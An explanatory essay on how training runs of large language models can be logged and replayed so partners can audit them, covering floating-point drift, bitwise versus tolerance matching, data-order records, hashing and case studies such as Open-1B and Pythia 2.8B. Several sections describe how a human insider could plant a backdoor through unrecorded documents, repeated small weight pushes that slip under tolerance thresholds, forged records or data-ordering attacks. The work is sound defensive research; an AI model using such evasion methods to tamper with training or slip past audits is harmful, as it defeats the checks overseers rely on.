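# What a training record must capture to make a frontier AI training run replayable

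## Training steps, replay and degrees of agreement

Replaying a training run means re-running some or all of the computation that produced an AI model and checking whether the result agrees with the one its developers recorded. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called weights. An inspector cannot tell from the weights alone which documents shaped them or whether somebody altered them during training. To find out, the inspector needs a training record, which is everything the developers logged about the run that a later party would use to replay it. Training consists of one operation repeated many thousands of times, and that operation determines what the record must contain.

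### One step of training

Training starts from weights set by a random number generator. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, already cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses the current weights to predict each token from the ones before it. A formula called the loss turns the errors into a single number, which is lower when the predictions are better. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Finally, an update rule called the optimizer changes all the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss.

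Most optimizers use earlier gradients as well as the newest one. The common ones, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, along with a count of the steps so far. These numbers, called the optimizer state, carry over from step to step as the weights do, but the finished model does not include them.

The size of the shift also depends on settings, of which the learning rate is the best known. Some models need random draws inside the step as well, for instance to switch off a random part of the network (a technique called dropout). And a program carries all of this out. Put together, a training step is a function:

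(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = F(θₜ, sₜ, Bₜ, rₜ, hₜ, P)

Here θₜ stands for the weights before step t, sₜ for the optimizer state, Bₜ for the batch, rₜ for the random draws and hₜ for the settings in force at that step. P is the program, including its code, the libraries it calls and the order in which the chips do the arithmetic. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) writes the step with three arguments (weights, optimizer state and batch) and treats the rest as part of a function that the trainer declares in advance. The longer list is more useful for record-keeping because settings and software can change during a run, and the record has to include those changes.

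Suppose the record fixes the starting weights and optimizer state, the program, and the batch, random draws and settings for every step. F then gives the weights and optimizer state after step one. Applying F to these and the recorded inputs for step two gives the next weights and optimizer state, and repeating this gives the final weights. So the record is sufficient if it determines every argument of F at every step, and insufficient from the first step where it leaves one undetermined.

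By this test, a record can omit loss curves and staff messages, which help people understand a run but aren't needed to replay it. In principle it can also omit the weights from the middle of the run, since the replay recomputes them. In practice, developers save those weights in checkpoints, which are copies of the complete state from which training can continue. Checkpoints make it possible to replay a single segment (the steps between two saved checkpoints) and compare the result with the checkpoint at its end.

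The argument depends on F being a function in the mathematical sense, with one output for each set of inputs. Real hardware meets that condition only when engineers work to ensure it.

### Who wants a replay

Suppose two companies or governments train a model together. Both have engineers with access to the computing cluster, and neither can vouch for the other's staff. An insider could add a few documents to the data, alter the weights between two steps, or change a setting for an hour and then change it back. The aim might be to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger. Ordinary tests of the finished model are unlikely to expose it, because the testers do not know the trigger. A replay can reveal the tampering without that knowledge. If the insider made an unrecorded change and the other partner re-runs the affected steps from the recorded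 inputs, the resulting weights should differ from the recorded ones.

The more everyday use is finding mistakes. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in a run on about a thousand GPUs (the graphics chips that do most AI training). After more than 3,000 steps, an alert went off on the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, toggling options and swapping components, and made no progress. The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It disturbed a few rows of one table under rare patterns of tokens. The loss was identical to that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 at step 3,081, too little to notice on a chart.

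For such cases, Zhou and colleagues built a system that takes short fingerprints of the intermediate results in two runs and reports the first place where they differ. In eight months of use at ByteDance, it helped diagnose 20 production bugs. A separate mode detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error.

These results are good evidence that engineers can compare large production runs bit for bit, but weaker evidence that such comparisons would catch sabotage. Unlike a race condition, an insider can choose the step and size of a change to evade the check, and may also be able to edit the record.

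### The training transcript

Proposals to keep such a record for an outside inspector grew out of arms control. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) takes nuclear inspections as a model and asks how governments might verify each other's large training runs. Under its proposal, firmware on the chips would save a copy of the weights in memory at random moments and log a fingerprint of it. The developer would store a "training transcript" consisting of the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and the intermediate checkpoints. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip could then demand the transcript that accounted for it. A footnote adds that with an optimizer such as Adam, the checkpoints should include the optimizer state, because the step function requires it.

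Shavit gave four reasons why the inspector could not simply re-run everything. Developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights. Re-running would take as much computation as the original training. Hardware noise would make two runs of the same updates drift apart, and a cheat might construct a false transcript that ended at the right weights. Shavit proposed sampling instead, following Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving ownership of a model. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs only the steps between them, and accepts the transcript if each result is close enough to the recorded one. To protect secrets, the re-runs would happen on a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of chips that both sides trust.

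Secrecy is a smaller obstacle between partners who train a model jointly than between rival states, because the partners already share the weights and probably much of the data. Cost, noise and forged records are still problems.

In a follow-up, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests for checking a training transcript and tried them on small language models, including GPT-2. They had the trainer commit to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They also relied on the fact that a model temporarily fits the text it has just processed better than other text, so a checker can test whether a checkpoint follows from the data claimed for it. The checks used as little as 1.3% of the original computation, but the paper concedes that a check requiring much less computation than training is nearly certain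 to miss a false data list that differs from the true one in only a few items. Liu and Sharma also object to tests based on this overfitting, because a model can fit all of its declared data and still have been trained on undeclared, poisoned text.

Work since then has gone in two directions, treaty design and engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) places the record inside a wider treaty scheme, in which organisations would confidentially declare their weights, data, training code and, where a protocol requires them, the intermediate results of computations. The verifier would, among other tasks, confirm that the declared models were produced as declared. On the engineering side, Liu and Sharma's system logs compact digests of the weights, optimizer state and data at every update and re-runs a random sample of the updates. In a run with 2.02 billion parameters (weights),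 it made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times the memory. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies sealed records and selective replay to outsourced fine-tuning, where a customer pays another firm to train an existing model further.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to scientific work, with models of only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It points out that later researchers constructed logs that passed the 2021 check with less computation than honest training requires. The *SciCheck* test, like the 2021 scheme and Shavit's, accepts a result that is merely close to the recorded one, because of how computers add.

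### Why two honest runs differ

Two teams that honestly follow the same recipe normally end up with different weights. The obvious cause is the seed, the number from which a random number generator derives all its draws. A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of documents. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the runs then reach different but equally valid results, so there is no single correct result to compare against. Logging the seed and how the program uses it removes this cause.

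Differences between replays are hard to eliminate because of how computers do arithmetic. They store most of the numbers in training in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each operation. For example, a machine that keeps three digits would add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 and get 1.00 if it worked from left to right, but 1.01 if it added the two small numbers first.

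- Grouped as (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004, the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.004 again, which again rounds to 1.00.
- Grouped as 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004), the small numbers first combine to 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

The exact answer is 1.008, so both results are off, even though the machine applied its rounding rule correctly each time. Real formats keep more digits than this, though not always many more. The usual 32-bit format holds about seven decimal digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in AI training, holds between two and three.

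Training consists largely of long sums. The gradient for a single weight adds up contributions from every token in the batch. A GPU splits this sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the chip and the software. The GPUs then add their gradients together in a collective operation, where the grouping depends on the number of machines and how the network connects them. Engineers can force the same grouping everywhere, but this usually slows training somewhat.

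Without such control, differences start in the last digits and grow. Slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient at the next step, and after enough steps two runs with identical inputs diverge visibly. Most of the schemes above therefore re-run short segments from a saved checkpoint, so the noise has little time to grow.

### Determinism and reproducibility

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small language model from the company Gensyn, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is reproducible if it returns the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU or two models of GPU. A program can therefore be deterministic on each of two machines and still give different results on them.

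The deterministic mode in common training software addresses only the same-machine case and does not fully guarantee agreement even there. Zhou and colleagues call the modes in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used frameworks, best-effort, and warn that a single library upgrade can break the agreement.

PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, is an early example of determinism at scale. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google engineered the training pipeline so that resuming from any checkpoint produced bitwise identical results, which meant constraining the whole hardware and software stack. This claim comes from the people who ran the system, and it does not cover whether a different kind of chip would have produced the same results from the same checkpoint.

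In a joint project, the distinction between deterministic and reproducible runs affects which machines an auditor can use. If the run is reproducible, the auditor can replay it on machines of their choosing. If it is only deterministic, the auditor needs the original cluster or an exact copy. The staff whose conduct is in question may control the original, and identical chips may be hard to find some years later.

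### Three degrees of agreement

A replay can match the training record to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues describe a spectrum from similar behaviour, through numerical closeness, to exact equality. To see how the three differ, suppose an insider begins planting a backdoor by adding five documents to one batch without recording them.

Similar behaviour means that two models score alike on tests or that their loss curves look the same. It is the only standard available when the partner trains a second model from a different seed, and it can catch gross failures. It would miss the five documents, because they are scattered among millions of tokens. Two runs can also have the same accuracy while their internal values differ throughout.

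A tolerance match means that the replayed weights lie within a chosen numerical distance of the recorded ones. Choi and colleagues use a relative distance. Let V be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W the recorded checkpoint at its end, and Ŵ the end point that the replay reaches. The error is

e = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to billions of dimensions. The top line measures how far apart the replay and the record finish, and the bottom line how far the weights travelled in the segment. A segment passes if e stays below a threshold ε with high probability over the hardware noise.

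A hypothetical example shows the weakness. Suppose the weights travel a distance of 2.0 in a segment and honest replays miss the recorded end point by about 0.02, an error of 1%. The threshold has to be higher than that, perhaps 2%. Suppose also that the five documents push the end point by 0.03. Random noise across billions of weights is almost at right angles to any particular push, so the two combine to about 0.036, or 1.8%, and the segment passes.

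The next replay begins from the recorded checkpoint, which already contains the push, so its error count resets to zero and the insider can push again. A hundred pushes in the same direction could add up to 3.0, more than the whole distance travelled in a segment, unless later training undid them.

Tightening the threshold helps only until honest runs begin to fail. Zhou and colleagues found no single tolerance that works across layers, data and models. A gap of 0.0001 may be harmless in one quantity but indicate a serious bug in another. *OVIG* (2026) adds that many replay checks reduce a whole segment to one distance between end points. That distance cannot distinguish harmless noise, spread thinly over all the weights, from a deliberate change of the same size.

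A bitwise match means that every stored bit agrees. If honest replays match bitwise, their error is zero, so the threshold can be zero too, leaving no margin for an insider's changes to go undetected. Five extra documents alter the gradient, and therefore at least some bits of the weights or the optimizer state. The comparison should cover both, because a coarse number format can round a tiny change out of the weights while it remains in the optimizer state.

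A bitwise match does not catch every problem. If the insider wrote the five documents into the record as ordinary data, the replay will train on them too and still match, so a match does not by itself rule out tampering. A replay will also match if a programming error produces the same wrong number every time. The standard is also hard for honest parties to meet, since one uncontrolled sum is enough to make a replay fail.

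*OVIG* calls bitwise replay difficult to deploy in optimized training for this reason. Zhou and colleagues did better than they expected, getting exact agreement between versions of the code several revisions apart, and between different training frameworks, provided both implemented the same model computation. They first fixed the seeds, the library settings and the order of the sums, then treated any remaining difference as a likely bug. ByteDance's production use makes this the stronger evidence on feasibility, though it comes from engineers who controlled both runs they compared.

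### Hashes, and a run that outsiders can replay

Two parties can check whether two large models are identical in every bit by comparing short digests made with a cryptographic hash function, instead of copying many gigabytes. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. With SHA-256, a standard choice, the digest is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest, or to recover an unknown file from its digest when the file is too varied to guess.

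Hashes work for bitwise matching but not for tolerance matching, because two models that differ only in the last digit of one weight have digests as different as those of two unrelated models. Zhou and colleagues' debugging system uses lighter fingerprints built on XOR, a quick bit-by-bit combination of numbers. These are adequate for catching accidental errors but would be a poor choice against an insider, since flipping the same bit in two numbers leaves a plain XOR of them unchanged.

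Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 training steps and 27.8 days of active computing. Gensyn released the full training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that anyone can re-run a single step on a consumer GPU, a PC processor or an Apple chip and check it for a bitwise match. Engineering problems interrupted the run, and the team restarted it from earlier checkpoints. Each time, they validated the restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

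The exactness slowed training. On the same cluster, a well-optimized PyTorch version of the model ran about five times faster. Partly for that reason, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and it trails that model on most benchmarks. PaLM had more than 300 times as many parameters as Open-1B. No public run of PaLM's size appears to offer the same kind of replay, so any claim that the method would work at that scale is an extrapolation.

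Even at this size, few people will replay the whole run. Its checkpoints divide it into about 810 segments. If an insider altered one segment, an auditor who re-runs ten at random has roughly one chance in 80 of picking the altered one. Gensyn's answer is to have many independent auditors each certify individual steps until together they have covered them all.

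## Recording which data entered each step

An auditor who certifies one step of Open-1B must run it on the same batch that Gensyn's cluster used. Data order here means the exact tokens, sequence by sequence, in the batch Bₜ that enters the step function at every step of the run. Developers who describe their data usually give much less, often a dataset name and perhaps a shuffling seed, which aren't enough to work out which tokens entered, say, step 40,000.

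### What a name, a set of files and a seed leave open

A dataset's name can refer to several different collections. The Pile, a public text dataset used to train many open models, exists in roughly four formats: with or without duplicate documents, and either shuffled in advance or not. Having the right files removes that ambiguity but doesn't determine the order in which the model saw the data. A random seed determines that order only in combination with the shuffling program, because different programs will turn the same seed into different orders.

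The order of the batches matters because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 1, and is trained by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradient is 2w on batch A and w − 3 on batch B, training on A and then B gives w = 1.02, while training on B and then A gives w = 0.96.

- A before B: the weight goes from 1 to 0.8, and then to 1.02.
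- B before A: the weight goes from 1 to 1.2, and then to 0.96.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, training on batch A then batch B gives final weights that differ from those given by the reverse order by approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Here g is a batch's gradient at the starting weights and H measures how fast that gradient changes as the weights move. The difference is small for any one pair of batches, but a long run contains many pairs.

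An attacker can harm a model without changing any of its training documents. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who only chooses which documents the model sees and when. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the basic form of the training step.) The attacker looks for a sequence whose updates point away from the direction that would lower the loss. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because reshuffling guided by a stand-in trained on the same batches did as much damage as reshuffling guided by the real model. In a joint project, an insider who controls the program that feeds the data could therefore do harm using only documents that both partners had approved, and a list of those documents would contain no trace of it.

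An example's position within a batch matters less because it affects only the rounding of the gradient sum, but the record must still include it for a bitwise match.

### Why the number of processors changes the batches

The data loader is the program that reads the files, cuts text into tokens and sends batches to the GPUs. Most loaders split the files among the GPUs before building batches, so the batches depend on the number of GPUs even when the files, seed and batch size stay the same. Suppose a dataset has four files, A to D, and each step uses four sequences. With two GPUs, one starts on file A and the other on file B, and each contributes two sequences, so the first batch is A1, A2, B1, B2. With four GPUs, each starts on its own file and contributes one sequence, so the first batch is A1, B1, C1, D1.

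Packing complicates this further because the loader joins short documents and splits long ones to fill the fixed-length sequences the model takes. The contents of each sequence therefore depend on everything the loader has already read, including the leftover text in its buffer. If a GPU receives a different share of the files, its leftovers differ, and so do all the sequences it builds from then on.

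Even with a fixed number of GPUs, a loader can produce different batches from run to run. Loaders normally use several worker processes in parallel, and if the workers write to one shared queue, the order of the sequences depends on which worker finishes first. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) reports this fault in an industrial system, where runs with identical settings differed by about 0.5% in mean average precision, a measure of prediction quality. Giving each worker its own queue and reading the queues in strict rotation, along with other measures to stabilize training, cut the difference to about 0.13%.

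Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Zephon*, measured how much the GPU count alone can matter. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens with 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, keeping the starting weights and total batch size fixed. With a standard loader, the final scores varied across the four GPU counts by 0.92 points on one common set of benchmarks and by 0.56 points on another, about four times the differences that researchers treat as meaningful. Zephon, their own loader, supplied identical batches at every GPU count, which they confirmed by hashing, and the spreads fell to 0.06 and 0.007 points. The grouping of the gradient sums still changed with the GPU count in the Zephon runs, so the data order must account for nearly all of the spread seen with the standard loader. The experiment covered only two seeds, and the loader's developers ran it, but the effect is large.

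A replay is very likely to run on a different number of GPUs than the original run, which can change the sequence of batches. The auditor will usually have fewer GPUs, and the original run may itself have changed size. Böther and colleagues cite a projection of one hardware failure every 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,000 GPUs, and a job may resume on fewer machines after a failure. They want what they call elastic determinism, meaning the same sequence of batches whatever the number of GPUs. Rounding can still make the weights differ even when the batches match.

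Hall, Zhou and Liang's *Levanter*, a Stanford training codebase released in 2023, made runs bitwise repeatable even after an interruption, and logged each run's code version, settings and installed packages. They noted that packing makes it hard to resume a data stream without starting over, and avoided this by saving the processed data in a cache. Resuming on a different number of host machines still broke reproducibility.

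### Open-1B's data stream

For Open-1B, Gensyn defines the data as one numbered sequence of windows (W₀, W₁, W₂, ...) before any GPU is involved. A window is a run of 4,097 consecutive tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and predicts the last 4,096, so each token after the first is the answer for the position before it. The sequence depends only on the seed (42) and the manifests, the files that list what the corpus contains. Donaghy and colleagues build it in five stages.

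1. A random generator, seeded with the run's seed alone, picks the source of the next document. There are four sources: two collections of web pages, one of code and one of scientific and mathematical text.
2. For each source, another generator shuffles the order of its shards, the files into which the source is divided. Its seed combines the run's seed, a hash of the source's name and the epoch, which is the number of complete passes through that source so far.
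3. Within each shard, a third generator shuffles the documents, using the same ingredients plus the shard's number.
4. The loader joins the selected documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and slices windows off the front.
5. A fixed schedule assigns a consecutive block of windows to each training step. If R processors share the work, processor r takes window Wₘ whenever m divided by R leaves the remainder r.

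The first-stage generator has to account for document length. Mathematical and scientific texts supply 8% of the tokens but average 6,743 tokens each, compared with 1,252 in the larger web collection, so the generator should pick them for only about 1.6% of documents. In the second stage, Gensyn hashes the source's name with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function gives a different value for the same name each time the program starts. An auditor who used Python's function would get different shard orders from the same seed.

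For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows, split evenly across 48 GPUs at 24 windows each. GPU number 5 loaded every window whose number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 48. If the cluster had shrunk to 24 GPUs, each would have loaded 48 windows, and the batch would have been the same. A single machine replaying the step loads all 1,152 in turn. If the windows can't be divided evenly among the GPUs, some GPUs sit idle.

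The batch-size schedule also determines which data enters each step. Open-1B used 768 windows per step for the first 4 billion tokens, 1,152 until 360 billion, and 2,304 after that. To find the windows for step 50,000, an auditor has to add up the batch sizes of all the steps before it. An unrecorded change in batch size, even for a single step, would shift every later batch.

Packing also makes the stream sensitive to changes in the corpus. Gensyn dropped empty documents before training and filtered two of the sources, one by quality and the other by licence and file size. If an auditor's copy of the corpus had one document more or fewer, the shuffle within that shard would change. Because the windows come from one continuous stream, later windows would also generally start at a different token. The same would happen if the auditor used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into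 tokens. So the record has to identify the filtered corpus and the tokenizer exactly.

To restart partway through the data stream, the loader needs a data cursor that records its position. Open-1B's cursor contains the number of documents taken from each source, the epoch count for each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the partial window left in the buffer. Leaving out the partial window would shift every later token. The cursor has no GPU-specific entries, so a cluster of any size can resume from it. The partial window makes up nearly all of the cursor's size and takes at most 16 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token.

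Zephon needs a larger cursor because it allows more complicated packing. It divides the data into a fixed number of independent streams, called lanes, and spreads them over the GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs moves whole lanes without altering their contents. Within a lane, the loader may keep several half-filled sequences open and place each new document wherever it fits. Böther and colleagues show that the starting state of such a packer can affect its output indefinitely. For example, suppose two copies of a packer each drop items of size 3 into two bins of capacity 10. If one copy starts with both bins empty and the other starts with one bin half full, they will keep filling their bins at different moments. Zephon therefore empties all the bins at fixed intervals, which increased the share of tokens wasted on padding by at most 0.37 percentage points in their tests. Its saved state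 stayed between 2.6 and 3.0 MiB in runs of 100 to 10,000 steps.

### Rules, lists and logged tokens

Open-1B records its data order as a program and a seed that generate it. A developer could instead log the documents or windows as the loader reads them, or log the tokens themselves. Open-1B trained on 400 billion tokens from documents averaging 1,356 tokens, so a document log would list roughly 295 million documents. Microsoft AI (2026) reports pre-training its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, 75 times as many.

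| What the record holds | Size for 400 billion tokens | Size for 30 trillion tokens | What a replay also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, seed and one cursor | kilobytes | kilobytes to megabytes | corpus, tokenizer and loader code |
| Document list, 8 bytes per entry | about 2.4 GB | about 180 GB | corpus, tokenizer and packing code |
| Tokens, 4 bytes each | 1.6 TB | 120 TB | nothing further for the batches |

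The size of the list for 30 trillion tokens is based on documents of the same average length as Open-1B's. If the developer cuts the corpus into windows before training, the list can hold window numbers instead, which would take about 0.8 GB for Open-1B's 98 million windows. Tokens are usually stored in four bytes each, but Open-1B's tokenizer has 128,256 different tokens, so 17 bits each would be enough. Packing them tightly would reduce 1.6 TB to 0.85 TB.

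Even the largest of these logs is practical to store. In the main phase of Open-1B, a step took about 28 seconds and used 4.7 million tokens, so a token log would have grown by 19 MB per step, less than a megabyte per second. A rule also saves less storage than the table suggests, because it is useless without the corpus. Open-1B's corpus is 450 billion tokens, and the run used 400 billion of them, so someone has to keep about as much data either way.

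The better reason to prefer a rule over a log is that it leaves an insider very little room to tamper with the data. An insider who slipped five extra documents into a batch might hide them from a replay by adding them to the log. Someone would then have to notice five odd entries among 295 million, or a few thousand odd tokens among 400 billion. With a rule, there is no list to add them to. An insider could also log an order chosen to damage the model, but nobody can choose the order when a rule sets it from a seed the partners agreed on before training.

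A rule describes what the loader should have done, so if a bug or crash made the loader skip a shard, the rule will generate the wrong batches. A list of documents written as the loader reads them captures these errors. A log of the tokens themselves still works if the corpus disappears, if a website withdraws its pages, or if nobody can get the old loader to run. But a token log is a complete copy of the training data, which developers may not want to show to outsiders. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, give copyright liability and competition as reasons for this reluctance. They suggest that a developer who wants outside checks could disclose part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

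It is sensible to declare the data order as a rule and have the loader hash each batch as it goes in. For Open-1B's 80,957 steps, the SHA-256 digests would take 2.6 MB. Without running the model, an auditor could regenerate any batch from the rule and compare hashes to check whether the loader had followed it. If the digests disagreed, a document list or token log would show which data had gone in instead.

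### The Pythia 2.8B case

The Pythia models show how hard it is to establish afterwards which data entered each training step. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released them for scientific study in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated version. It published the data, its order and the intermediate checkpoints, and few developers have disclosed more.

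Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that EleutherAI had probably trained the model published as Pythia 2.8B deduplicated on the standard Pile, contrary to its documentation. They noticed the discrepancy while testing a method for tracing one model's descent from another. Like the tests of Choi and colleagues, the method relies on a model fitting text it saw recently in training better than text it saw earlier. If a model trained on a dataset in a known order, the probability it assigns to each passage should rise slightly with the passage's position in that order. The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear over as many as a million passages. The model showed this correlation for the standard Pile, and the probability of one so strong arising by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰.

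The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to check this by replay. The experimenter trained from the published step-0 checkpoint with each version of the Pile and measured which run ended closer to EleutherAI's published weights. The measures included the straight-line distance between the replayed and published weights and their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Someone at EleutherAI confirmed which of two software environments the original run had used. As a control, the experimenter repeated the test with the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, whose data nobody doubted.

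The original run used 64 GPUs, but the experimenter had 8 or 16. To imitate the larger cluster, each GPU processed several small batches in turn and summed their gradients before each update (gradient accumulation). The table gives the distance from the published weights.

| Replay | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, 16 GPUs, 8 small batches each | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 2.8B, 8 GPUs, 16 small batches each | 2.72 | 3.00 |
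| 2.8B, 8 GPUs, 32 small batches each | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 70M control, step 128 | 5.06 | 3.89 |
| 70M control, step 1,000 | 121.67 | 113.34 |

The suspect 2.8B model was closer to the standard Pile in every comparison, and the control was closer to the deduplicated Pile, as expected. The experimenter called this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that the 2.8B model had trained on the standard version. Changing the GPU type or software version made almost no difference.

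The caution is justified because the numerical noise was larger than the signal. Going from 8 small batches to 32 moved the replay by 1.39, about five times the 0.27 gap between the two datasets at the closest setting. Only the consistent direction of the gap supports the conclusion. The replays also could not establish the order of the data within a dataset. In the control, the experimenter replayed the deduplicated, preshuffled Pile with and without an additional shuffle and confirmed that the two gave different tokens. They ended at almost the same distance from the published weights, 3.89 and 3.93. A third ordering of the deduplicated text finished at 5.14, slightly further away than the wrong dataset at 5.06, so this measure may not distinguish the right text in the wrong order from the wrong text.

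Several releases of the standard 2.8B model also had corrupt checkpoint files, and in one release every checkpoint was a copy of the final weights. EleutherAI is fixing them. Together, the correlation test and the replay make it very likely that the documentation names the wrong dataset. If EleutherAI had saved a 32-byte digest of each step's batch, anyone could have hashed the first batch of each version of the Pile and found out within minutes which one was used.

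### Hashes of names and hashes of contents

A hash helps only if it is computed over the right files. FedBrew, a research tool from Umeå University, simulates federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Its generator writes a data file for each client and a manifest that describes how the files divide up the dataset. Each experiment's log includes a hash of the manifest. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (Dadras and Yurtsever, 2026) notes that this hash identifies the manifest, not the contents of the clients' files.

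Before training, FedBrew checks that the files exist and that their sizes, data types and value ranges match the manifest. These checks catch a missing file or a mix-up of formats, but they would not catch someone replacing fifty examples in a file with fifty others of the same type. The manifest and its hash would stay the same, and two runs would appear from the log to have used the same data.

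A manifest can reveal changes to the data if it lists a SHA-256 digest of each file's contents next to the file's name. If someone edits a file, its digest no longer matches the manifest, and updating the manifest to match changes the manifest's own hash. That one 32-byte hash therefore covers the entire corpus. The order of the documents needs separate protection, since the same files can feed a run in any order. The documentation page *data pipeline*, which gives instructions for rebuilding a training set, includes a checksum for confirming that a rebuilt set starts from the same list of documents in the same order.

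Open-1B seeds its shuffling with the SHA-256 digest of each source's name. That digest would stay the same if somebody replaced every document in the source. It was never meant to identify the documents, so an auditor should not take it as evidence about them.

### Data that the run generates itself

The discussion so far applies to data that existed before training. After the first phase, called pre-training, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each batch then consists largely of the model's own output, so it cannot be read from an existing file or reproduced by a shuffling rule.

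In principle, a replay could have the model write the same outputs again from the same weights and random draws. Text generation would then have to be bitwise reproducible, as well as training, because one different token early in an answer can change all the tokens after it. A model that runs code or searches a database also gets back results that depend on the state of the world at that moment. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning program retrain, gives timestamps, generated file paths and database messages as examples. Any of these can alter the model's next prompt and therefore the rest of the batch, even with every seed fixed. The scores may also be impossible to obtain again if a person did the grading, or if an outside model did and its owner has since changed it.

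The developer has to keep the batch. The program retrain saves it just before the update. It stores the tokens of each attempt, the probability the model gave each token when generating it, and the advantages, which measure how much better an attempt did than expected. It also stores token masks and the state of the random generators. A manifest records SHA-256 digests of these contents, the settings and the starting weights, so the manifest's own digest also covers the data. During the replay, the program loads no dataset, calls no tools and generates no text.

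In a test of this system, the replay had the same inputs, random state and loss as the original step but produced different final weights. The two updates pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9965, and the distance between them was 8.2 to 8.4% of the length of an update. A second replay with identical inputs differed by a similar amount. retrain attributes the differences to arithmetic on the GPU. The feature covers only one step on one GPU, so it shows that a developer can capture the batch exactly, but not how well the method would work across a long run on a large cluster.

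For an audit between partners, saving only the final batch is not enough. Advantages are calculated from the grader's scores, so if an insider raised the scores of a few chosen attempts, the saved batch would contain altered advantages and a replay would reproduce them. The record should therefore also include the raw scores, the tool results and the code that turns scores into advantages, so that an auditor can redo the calculation and re-grade a sample. It should also list the attempts that the program discarded. Böther and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning pipelines filter and regroup the model's attempts before training on them, and when many machines generate text at once, which attempts reach a given batch may depend on which machine finished first.

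A reinforcement-learning log takes several times as much storage per token as a pre-training log. Because retrain stores probabilities and advantages as 8-byte numbers, each 4-byte token takes about 20 bytes if both numbers are stored with every token. A hypothetical reinforcement-learning phase of one trillion tokens would need 20 TB, or 12 TB with 4-byte numbers, not counting raw tool output. That is still well below the 120 TB needed to log 30 trillion pre-training tokens. However, a developer could not rebuild a lost batch from a corpus, as they could in pre-training.

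## Recording random numbers, schedules and manual changes

Besides the batch, the step function has two inputs that can change between steps, the random draws rₜ and the settings hₜ. Developers normally generate both from short rules, so a record can hold a seed instead of every random draw and a few lines of configuration instead of thousands of learning rates. A replay goes wrong if the auditor's software applies those rules differently, or if somebody overrode them during the run.

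### Why a seed is not enough

A computer makes random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure whose output only looks random. The same program gives the same sequence from the same seed every time, but a training record needs more than the seed.

The same seed can produce different random numbers in different libraries, even when they use the same algorithm. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) tested four Python interfaces to the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator. They seeded each with 42 and asked for a number between 0 and 1. Python's own module returned 0.639, NumPy's two interfaces returned 0.375 and 0.542, and PyTorch returned 0.882. The results differ because libraries have different ways of filling the generator's internal state from one small seed. That state consists of 624 numbers and an index,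 about 2.4 KB in all.

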